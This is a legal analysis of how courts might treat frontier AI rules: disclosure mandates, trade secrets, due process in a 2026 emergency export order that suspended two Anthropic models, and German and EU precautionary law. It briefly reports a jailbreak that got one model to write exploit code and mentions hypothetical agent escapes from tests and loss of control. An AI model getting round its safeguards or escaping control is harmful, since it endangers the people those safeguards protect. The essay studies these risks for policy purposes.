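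By two votes to one, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It treated these figures as facts about a company that matter to investors. But it held that California probably could not require companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, and that all of SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court objected that SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

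A frontier safety plan resembles an SB 261 climate report. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* notes that a company writing such a report has to choose its assumptions and time horizons and explain who manages the risk. Under SB 53, California's frontier law, a developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it governs the process. The statute also defines catastrophic risk. A developer that regards loss of control as science fiction could argue, as the social media companies did, that California is making it discuss its product in the state's terms.

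California has a good argument for requiring much of the plan. A developer that says it tests every model's ability to help with pathogens, and withholds any model that scores above a set level, is describing its own procedures. The state could check that statement, and the developer can make it without agreeing that a catastrophe is likely. The table applies the *Sanchez* reasoning to four things a law might make a developer publish.

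| Required statement | Fact or judgment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escaped from a test on a given date | Fact about a past event | Probably valid |
| A model's score on a specified test | Measured fact, though experts may dispute its meaning | Probably valid |
| The developer's procedures for testing and safeguards | Fact about the company, mixed with judgment about what counts as dangerous | Uncertain |
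| The developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe | Prediction | Probably void |

Older safety law helps the state defend disclosure rules about uncertain risks. Since 1999, American plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to file risk plans that include a worst-case accident. Like AI risk disclosures, these plans describe events that may never happen. But scientists largely agree about what a chlorine leak does, whereas they disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control. California would be on safer legal ground if it required plans only for dangers that a developer can test for.

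The commercial-speech argument is also weak because the people a frontier law protects are mostly not the developer's customers. Someone who dies in a pandemic, for example, may never have bought access to a model. California could reply that customers and investors care about disasters too, since a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. But SB 261's express focus on financial risk did not save it.

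National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. He reasoned that figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful. If the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court adopted his view, even a requirement that AI developers disclose plain test results might face strict scrutiny.

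Under strict scrutiny, California would have a compelling interest in preventing mass death but would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. In *Sanchez*, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. Voluntary reporting looks realistic for AI because several developers already publish safety plans, although a company can withdraw a voluntary plan. The equivalent of regulating emissions would be a direct limit on dangerous models. That would burden developers far more than a duty to publish a plan, but a court might prefer it because it compels no speech.

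The state would also need evidence that disclosure reduces the danger. The *Sanchez* majority credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so researchers cannot measure whether disclosure makes them less frequent. California could instead study whether developers that publicly report incidents fix security flaws sooner.

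### Reports that only a regulator sees

A state could avoid some of these objections by collecting reports and keeping them confidential. The company would not have to make a public statement, and readers could not mistake the state's concerns for the company's. SB 53 already does this in part by exempting incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law.

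*X Corp.* and *Sanchez* do not show how a court would treat a confidential report. In *X Corp.*, the social media companies sent their reports to the attorney general, but the law required him to publish them. California's air regulator also makes the emissions data in *Sanchez* public, as *Split Decision* (National Law Review, 2026) points out. *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow*, also in National Law Review, concludes more broadly from the climate ruling that the law may require a company's board to learn about a risk even where the state cannot make the company announce it.

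Courts can still block a disclosure requirement when the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, and he had to keep them confidential. The court objected that the requirement made companies give opinions about harm to children and act as censors for the state. A report on whether a model can hack into a power station would not raise the censorship concern, but it might still contain opinions.

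The state also cannot justify a secret report as information for consumers, so it would have to argue that officials need the report to enforce a safety rule or respond to an emergency. That argument is strong for a report that an AI agent has escaped, because officials may be able to limit the damage. It is weaker for a general essay on future risks if the agency has no power to act on it.

### Trade secrets

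A developer with no free speech objection may still be able to claim compensation for lost trade secrets. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides because it could not sell them without the agency's approval. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

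The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may have to pay for disclosing them. Whether it had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim for that data. The Court did not block the statute, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

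xAI's claim falls between these two situations. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, so some developers had no warning. But California had never promised them secrecy. For newer models, the state can say that developers knew the rule before release. They can answer that Monsanto received a government licence in exchange for its data, while an AI company needs no licence to offer a chatbot.

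The comparison to an ingredient label is also of limited help here. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because the recipes were valuable secrets. xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals. But AB 2013 requires only a summary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published theirs, so xAI would need to identify a secret that the summary would reveal.

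SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full text for five years. But a developer might redact the test details that outsiders need to judge its plan. An independent auditor, which only Illinois requires, could check the redacted parts.

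## What procedure is owed when the government stops a model first

A duty to disclose leaves the model on the market, but an official who believes a model is dangerous may want to stop it at once and hear the developer's side later. Due process normally requires a hearing first, but for more than a century courts have let officials act without one in an emergency if the owner can contest the decision soon afterwards.

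### When officials may act before a hearing

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse so that they could destroy it as rotten. The company refused, and the city blocked deliveries to and from the building. The company said that the poultry was fit to eat and that the city had time for a hearing because the food was in cold storage. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy food before a hearing, because the owner could sue the inspectors afterwards and recover its loss if the food had been sound. The risk of having to pay damages also gives inspectors a good reason to examine food before destroying it.

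*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) concerned a federal law that let inspectors close a surface coal mine immediately if it put the public or the environment in imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The closure lapsed after 30 days unless officials held an informal public hearing at or near the mine. A lower court had struck these provisions down, partly because inspectors had closed some mines by mistake. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that errors occur in every regulatory programme and that this one gave operators a prompt way to correct them.

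To decide how much procedure is enough in other settings, courts use *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving federal disability benefits until officials concluded, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he could work again. They gave him their reasons and let him reply in writing, but stopped the payments before any hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
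2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help.
3. What the government needs, including the cost and delay of extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost, 6–2. The majority thought that medical reports were fairly reliable and that he would receive back pay if he won the later hearing. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge had already lost his house and furniture and that his family was sleeping in one bed.

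National security changes what the government must reveal, but it does not remove the duty to give a hearing. In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in and near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have told Ralls what it was deciding, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Classified evidence could stay secret. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. It left the president to decide whether the wind farms endangered the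 Navy.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company "until further notice" to have an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could in theory have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check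 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not describe the flaw that would let them do damage. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*, also mentions reports that officials were concerned about unauthorised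 Chinese access.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a few minor weaknesses that other public models could find too. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concern and whether they had shown Anthropic the facts behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

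Reports also conflict on when the models came back. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, wrote that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was still in force. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 Suspended US Export Controls* (2026) withdrew the same claim, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22. Anthropic's own timeline, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), includes no such early return. The dates that the official letters and the company's posts support are these:

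| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic switches both models off |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June 26 letter referred to an annex of approved organisations, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that it did not mention Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Mythos 5 was still not publicly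 available after the controls ended, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which further partners should receive it.

Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic's list of promises includes early government access to powerful models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The June 2 executive order had left early access voluntary. Anthropic had been helping officials with that policy for weeks and might have offered all this anyway, but it made the promises while the department controlled whether it could sell its best products.

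The order also affected OpenAI, although it did not name the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would, at the government's request, first release its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. A company that agrees to such an informal request has no order to appeal.

### Whether using a model online is an export

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The duty starts immediately, without a published draft or public comment. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)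 calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations restricts exports that may serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

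The regulation fits the order awkwardly because the order was aimed at Chinese and Russian spies but also cut off Canadian programmers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Commerce could answer that a spy can open an account in any country under a false name, but a spy who can pass as a Canadian can probably pass as an American, and the order let Americans keep using the models. The four House members raised a separate statutory problem by asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that, on their reading, the Act requires before officials single out an emerging technology for control.

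Commerce also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer goes to Toronto. Rozenshtein considers three things the department might have been trying to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the flaw. It is less clear whether the model's answers count as technology. The regulations include "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a hacking tool might qualify. The objection in the Harvard Law Review essay is that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not their answers, and did not identify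 any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

Commerce's legal position therefore depended on access counting as an export. The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the bureau explained in 2016 that the mere ability to access technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use, though a bill that has passed one chamber is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

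The department's best argument is that access to a model can transfer the technology. In distillation, someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it could hardly deny that the danger is real. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good answer, although distillation may be easier to do on a large scale than reverse engineering.

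Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. But its main argument is that customers never receive the model, which would make it hard for the company to argue that it has published the model.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay is more persuasive on ordinary customers' access, because after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to accept Commerce's reading of the 2018 Act. The major questions doctrine would give her another reason to doubt that Congress meant export law to be a licensing system for AI.

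### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

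Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It wanted the judge to cancel the order and, in the meantime, stop the government from enforcing it.

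Legion argued that the models were informational materials, which the 1977 Act exempts, but Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act, which has no such exemption. The 2018 Act also removes the bureau's actions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, though according to Lawfare, courts can still hear a separate challenge to the bureau's statutory authority. Legion's best argument was therefore that Congress had never authorized Commerce to treat online access as an export.

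A due process claim by a customer would probably have failed. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care there, although many would have to move. The government had acted against the home, and the residents' loss was indirect, much like Legion's.

No judge ruled on these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The department could send another developer the same kind of letter, and the developer's lawyers would have no ruling to rely on.

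### The *Mathews* factors applied to the order

If Anthropic had gone to court on the morning of June 13 claiming a denial of due process, it would first have had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The government could have cited that case against any claim about customers abroad. Anthropic would have had a stronger claim based on its existing contracts and its American business, which the order had also shut down in practice. Officials might have replied that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans, but that reply would be weak if Anthropic had no other way to obey the order the same evening.

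On the first factor, the company's loss was large but temporary. Anthropic said the order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the product was three days old, and the company's other models stayed on sale. Eldridge could expect back pay if he won, and the Chicago warehouse could sue for the value of its poultry. Anthropic could expect no such compensation, because federal law bars damages claims over most discretionary decisions by regulators. A court should give more weight to a temporary loss when nobody will compensate for it.

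Anthropic's case is strongest on the second factor, the risk of a mistake. The order depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, a technical question that tests could answer within days. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These were the company's own tests, but the Commerce Department has an AI testing centre that could have checked them. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers have since agreed that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong.

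The government can point out that Anthropic changed the product by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. So Amazon had found a flaw worth fixing, even if a minor one. Still, showing Anthropic the report and asking for a comparison with other models would have taken little effort and might have changed the decision. If Sacks is right, part of that conversation took place, but a request to fix a flaw is less useful to a company than evidence of the flaw.

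The third factor, the government's need, favours Commerce more than its critics allow. A jailbreak can spread online within hours. A foreign intelligence service that used one to find weaknesses in American networks would still know about those weaknesses after Anthropic fixed the flaw. Nobody knows in the first hours how serious a new flaw is, so an official who waits to be certain may act too late to prevent harm.

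The government also had reasons for secrecy. Publishing the technique would have shown everyone how to use it, and any intelligence about Chinese access was probably classified. Neither reason justifies withholding the unclassified details from Anthropic, whose engineers had to repair the flaw, and *Ralls* would have required the government to share them.

A judge who weighed these factors would probably have let Commerce stop the models for a few days. The procedure that followed is harder to defend. A mine operator could demand an answer within five days, but Lutnick's letter set no date for a decision, and the House members had to ask what would end the controls and who would decide. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to Commerce, which had just stopped its models.

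The controls lasted 18 days, less than the 30 that the mining law allowed before a hearing, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials during that time. A judge might call that adequate. But the short wait depended on both sides wanting a quick settlement, and a company with less influence could have waited much longer.

A court did find a due process violation in the Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 (*Order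 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that the government had punished the company for its criticism, violated the procurement statute and denied it the process it was owed beforehand, and had shown no urgency that could excuse the lack of prior process. She noted that a day after the designation, a senior official was still negotiating a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Huamani (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A narrower case, in which the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) filed a brief, was still pending before the D.C. Circuit on August 28.

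Lin's ruling does not show that the June order was also retaliation, because Commerce was responding to a report of an actual flaw. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Written reasons would have helped a judge and the public determine whether the order was a safety measure or retaliation.

### How the four views read the episode

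On the speech-protection view, the order was a prior restraint on the models' output to users, most of whom had no connection with the danger. That argument is strong when applied to a Canadian who wanted help drafting a contract, but weaker when applied to code that breaks into computers, the capability that worried Commerce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises the practical objection that all software has flaws, so a government that can withdraw a model whenever someone finds one could shut down the whole industry.

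Supporters of the ordinary-regulation view would compare the order to a product recall. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without a prior hearing, and few people thought this was unconstitutional. But two crashes had already killed 346 people, and Congress had given the agency power to issue emergency orders about aircraft. Commerce acted with no reported victims and had to rely on a law about exports. The comparison supports giving somebody this power, but it does not show that Lutnick had it.

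The deference view fits the evening of June 12 better than it fits most AI rules, because officials had to decide quickly on information that a judge might not have. It fits the following two weeks less well. The feared harm was hacking and espionage, which can be very serious, but Lutnick did not claim that mass death was likely. Anthropic could also switch the models off at any time, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights. And if Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed little of the risk, because other models matched Fable 5 in those tests. One of them, Kimi K2.7, was made by a Chinese company, and Chinese intelligence could use it without US permission.

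The episode supports the procedural view most. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, criticizes the administration for using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" ten days after disclaiming mandatory licences. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Earlier that month, its chief executive had argued for a power to block models that outside assessors found too risky. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards.

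Such a statute would still have to let officials act before a hearing, because some flaws are too urgent to wait for one. Congress could copy much of the mining law. It could require written reasons within a day, the unclassified evidence within two days, and a ruling from someone outside the agency within five. It could also make the order expire after 30 days unless officials had held a hearing. Under those rules, Commerce could have stopped Fable 5 on the same Friday evening. By the following Wednesday, it would have had to persuade an independent reviewer that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not already get from other models.

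## How European courts treat uncertain dangers

When an AI rule is challenged, a European judge, unlike an American one, may have to ask whether the government has done too little as well as whether it has done too much. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects life and physical integrity, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) reads that right as requiring the state to protect people from dangers that others create. A government can cite this duty to defend a safety law, and citizens can cite it to demand one, although judges have enforced it cautiously.

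### A reactor and the risk that citizens must bear

In December 1972 German officials issued the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A regional court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a plant that used plutonium, so the case went to the constitutional court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court agreed that only the legislature may decide whether a country uses nuclear power, because the decision affects everyone's freedom and living conditions, but held that parliament had done so by passing the Act. It also accepted the Act's loose wording, which required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", because rigid rules would have gone out of date and protected people less.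 The same reasoning supports an AI statute that requires up-to-date safeguards over one that relies on a fixed threshold of computing power.

The judges did not require a plant to be free of risk. They reasoned, in a passage quoted in Gerd Winter's *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013), that requiring "absolute safety" would overestimate what people can know and would stop the state from licensing any technology. Citizens therefore have to bear the residual risk beyond the limits of "practical reason". But the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be. This reasoning resembles the formula Learned Hand applied to speech in *Dennis*.

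"Practical reason" is vague, but engineers could give it some content. According to Winter, who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, experts commonly understood that the worst accident, a core meltdown with a containment leak, had to have a probability below about one in a million per year of reactor operation. They revised this approach after Chernobyl, and after September 11 a federal court stopped treating terrorist attacks on nuclear sites as a residual risk. A German court would have no comparable figure for an AI system that escapes human control.

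The *Kalkar* judges added that the legislature may have to reconsider its decision if circumstances change. According to Marth's *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder*, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never operated because the state government refused the final licence. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, parliament ordered all German reactors to close by the end of 2022. Kersten (2012) reports in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* that the government's ethics commission thought the accident had changed how people perceived nuclear risk, but not the risk itself.

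In *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the Bundesverfassungsgericht found Germany's nuclear closure law largely constitutional. The court let parliament respond to Fukushima without new findings about German reactors, but required it to compensate operators for some investments and some of the electricity it had earlier allowed them to produce. A German legislature might similarly be able to restrict AI after a disaster abroad, even without learning much about models at home, if it was fair to companies that had relied on the old law.

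### The warning that nobody had to disprove

American judges dismissed the suit against the Large Hadron Collider because the plaintiffs lacked standing. German judges said more about the feared danger when they considered a similar complaint. The complainant, a German citizen living in Zurich, also feared that the collider might create black holes, and thought the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, which helps to run the collider's parent organisation, to press for a limit on the collider's collision energy.

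The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) refused to take up a woman's complaint that a research project could destroy the Earth, although it started from principles that favoured her. It held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that current science must practically rule out a scientific project's potential for apocalyptic damage. But she had to explain coherently how the damage could happen. She had relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline, and she argued that the government had to disprove the danger by experiment. The judges answered that anyone could then stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. They refused to relax the requirement even though the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth.

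This is a good answer to the problem of tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous losses, because the claimant must explain what would cause the loss before its size counts. The Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* also quotes the court's remark that overwhelming scientific opinion saw no danger in the experiments.

A German who sued over AI would have a stronger case than the collider complainant. According to the same order, the state must take suitable precautions against a catastrophe if scientists are discussing an intelligible way it could happen, or if experts cannot fully exclude it. Prominent AI researchers publish arguments about loss of control. But the claimant would still have to show that the state had taken no precautions or that its measures were plainly inadequate, and the government could point to the European Union's AI Act.

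### Freedom after 2030

Complainants in a climate change case met the same obstacle but won on a different argument. Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but gave few details about later years. The complainants included children, residents of German islands, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) rejected the claim that Germany had failed to protect life and health from climate change. The court would find such a failure only if the state had done nothing, had chosen manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate measures, or had fallen significantly short of the goal of protection. Germany had a climate target and could reduce some of the harm by adapting to warming, for example with better flood defences. Universal Rights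 Group's *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court* argues that this test makes a failure too hard to establish.

The complainants who lived in Germany succeeded with an argument about their future freedom. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, and the constitution obliges the state to reach climate neutrality. An official advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Act would have used up most of that by 2030 and left less than a billion tonnes for all later years. The state might then have had to restrict people's lives drastically. The judges held that parliament could not postpone so much of the burden, and gave it until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would be reduced after 2030.

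The law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther stresses that the violation lay in this threat to future liberties, not in a failure to protect. Minnerop, in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets*, thinks the decision revolutionised the German concept of interference with rights, because the restrictions were still in the future.

Someone could adapt the argument to AI by saying that if companies publish dangerous weights now, the state will later have to monitor every biology laboratory and large computer. The argument is imaginative but probably too weak to win. The climate judges could estimate how much of a fixed budget would be left, but nobody can measure how much future freedom releasing a model uses up. The judges also relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law, and the Basic Law has no such article about technology. Article 20a requires the state to protect the natural foundations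 of life with future generations in mind, and obliges the legislature to take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" that serious or irreversible harm is possible, even when the science is uncertain.

### What Pfizer could not stop

The EU's courts have dealt more often with the opposite complaint, from companies that think a regulator has acted too soon. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines useless. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

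In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle. The judges said that a regulator may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. But it may act before the harm has occurred or research has proved the risk, as long as the available data adequately support the risk's existence.

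The judges held that experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and that officials who answer to the public then decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials may depart from their own experts' conclusions if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. In this case they could cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of rats.

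American regulators had to find that benzene posed a significant risk before they could act. The *Pfizer* standard is more lenient, since it requires scientific support but no minimum probability. It is fairly close to the weak version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein defends. A controlled trial in which an AI model clearly helped novices make a pathogen would probably meet the *Pfizer* standard, but a survey of researchers' estimates of extinction risk probably would not.

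### Proportionality applied to a ban on publishing weights

A regulator with enough evidence must still choose a proportionate measure. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a legal basis, leave the essence of the right intact, and be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

Suppose the EU tried to prevent a man-made pandemic by banning anyone from publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

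1. *Suitability.* The ban has to contribute to its aim, but need not achieve it completely. It would keep some dangerous models from people who could strip out their safeguards. A developer could answer that equally capable weights are available from other countries. If that were true of every model the ban covered, the ban would prevent very little.
2. *Necessity.* The ban fails if a milder rule would protect people equally well. The obvious candidate is a rule that stops publication only when a model gives substantial help with a pathogen in tests. The EU could reply that tests miss abilities that users discover later, but it would need evidence that they miss enough to justify banning models that pass.
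3. *Balance.* Even a necessary rule must not cost too much for what it achieves. Researchers would lose the chance to study and adapt the models, although the public could still use them through the developer's website. On the other side are a great many lives, if the danger is real.

The ban would be most vulnerable on necessity, because it treats a harmless large model like a dangerous one. A version based on tests, with a fixed date for reviewing them, would have a good chance of being upheld. The result also depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. On complex technical matters, EU courts usually annul a legislative choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate, but they are stricter when a law seriously interferes with a fundamental right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a law requiring telephone and internet companies to store data about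 nearly everyone's communications, because it went further than strictly necessary.

European courts and American courts applying strict scrutiny both ask whether a milder rule would work. European judges also consider it part of their job to weigh the value of the speech openly against the value of the lives, which the American courts would not do.

### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates what it calls systemic risk, but does not ban publishing large models. Systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's SB 53, the EU definition sets no thresholds of deaths or dollars,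 so it can include harms far smaller than a catastrophe. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may try to show that its model is exceptional and presents no systemic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also:

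- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

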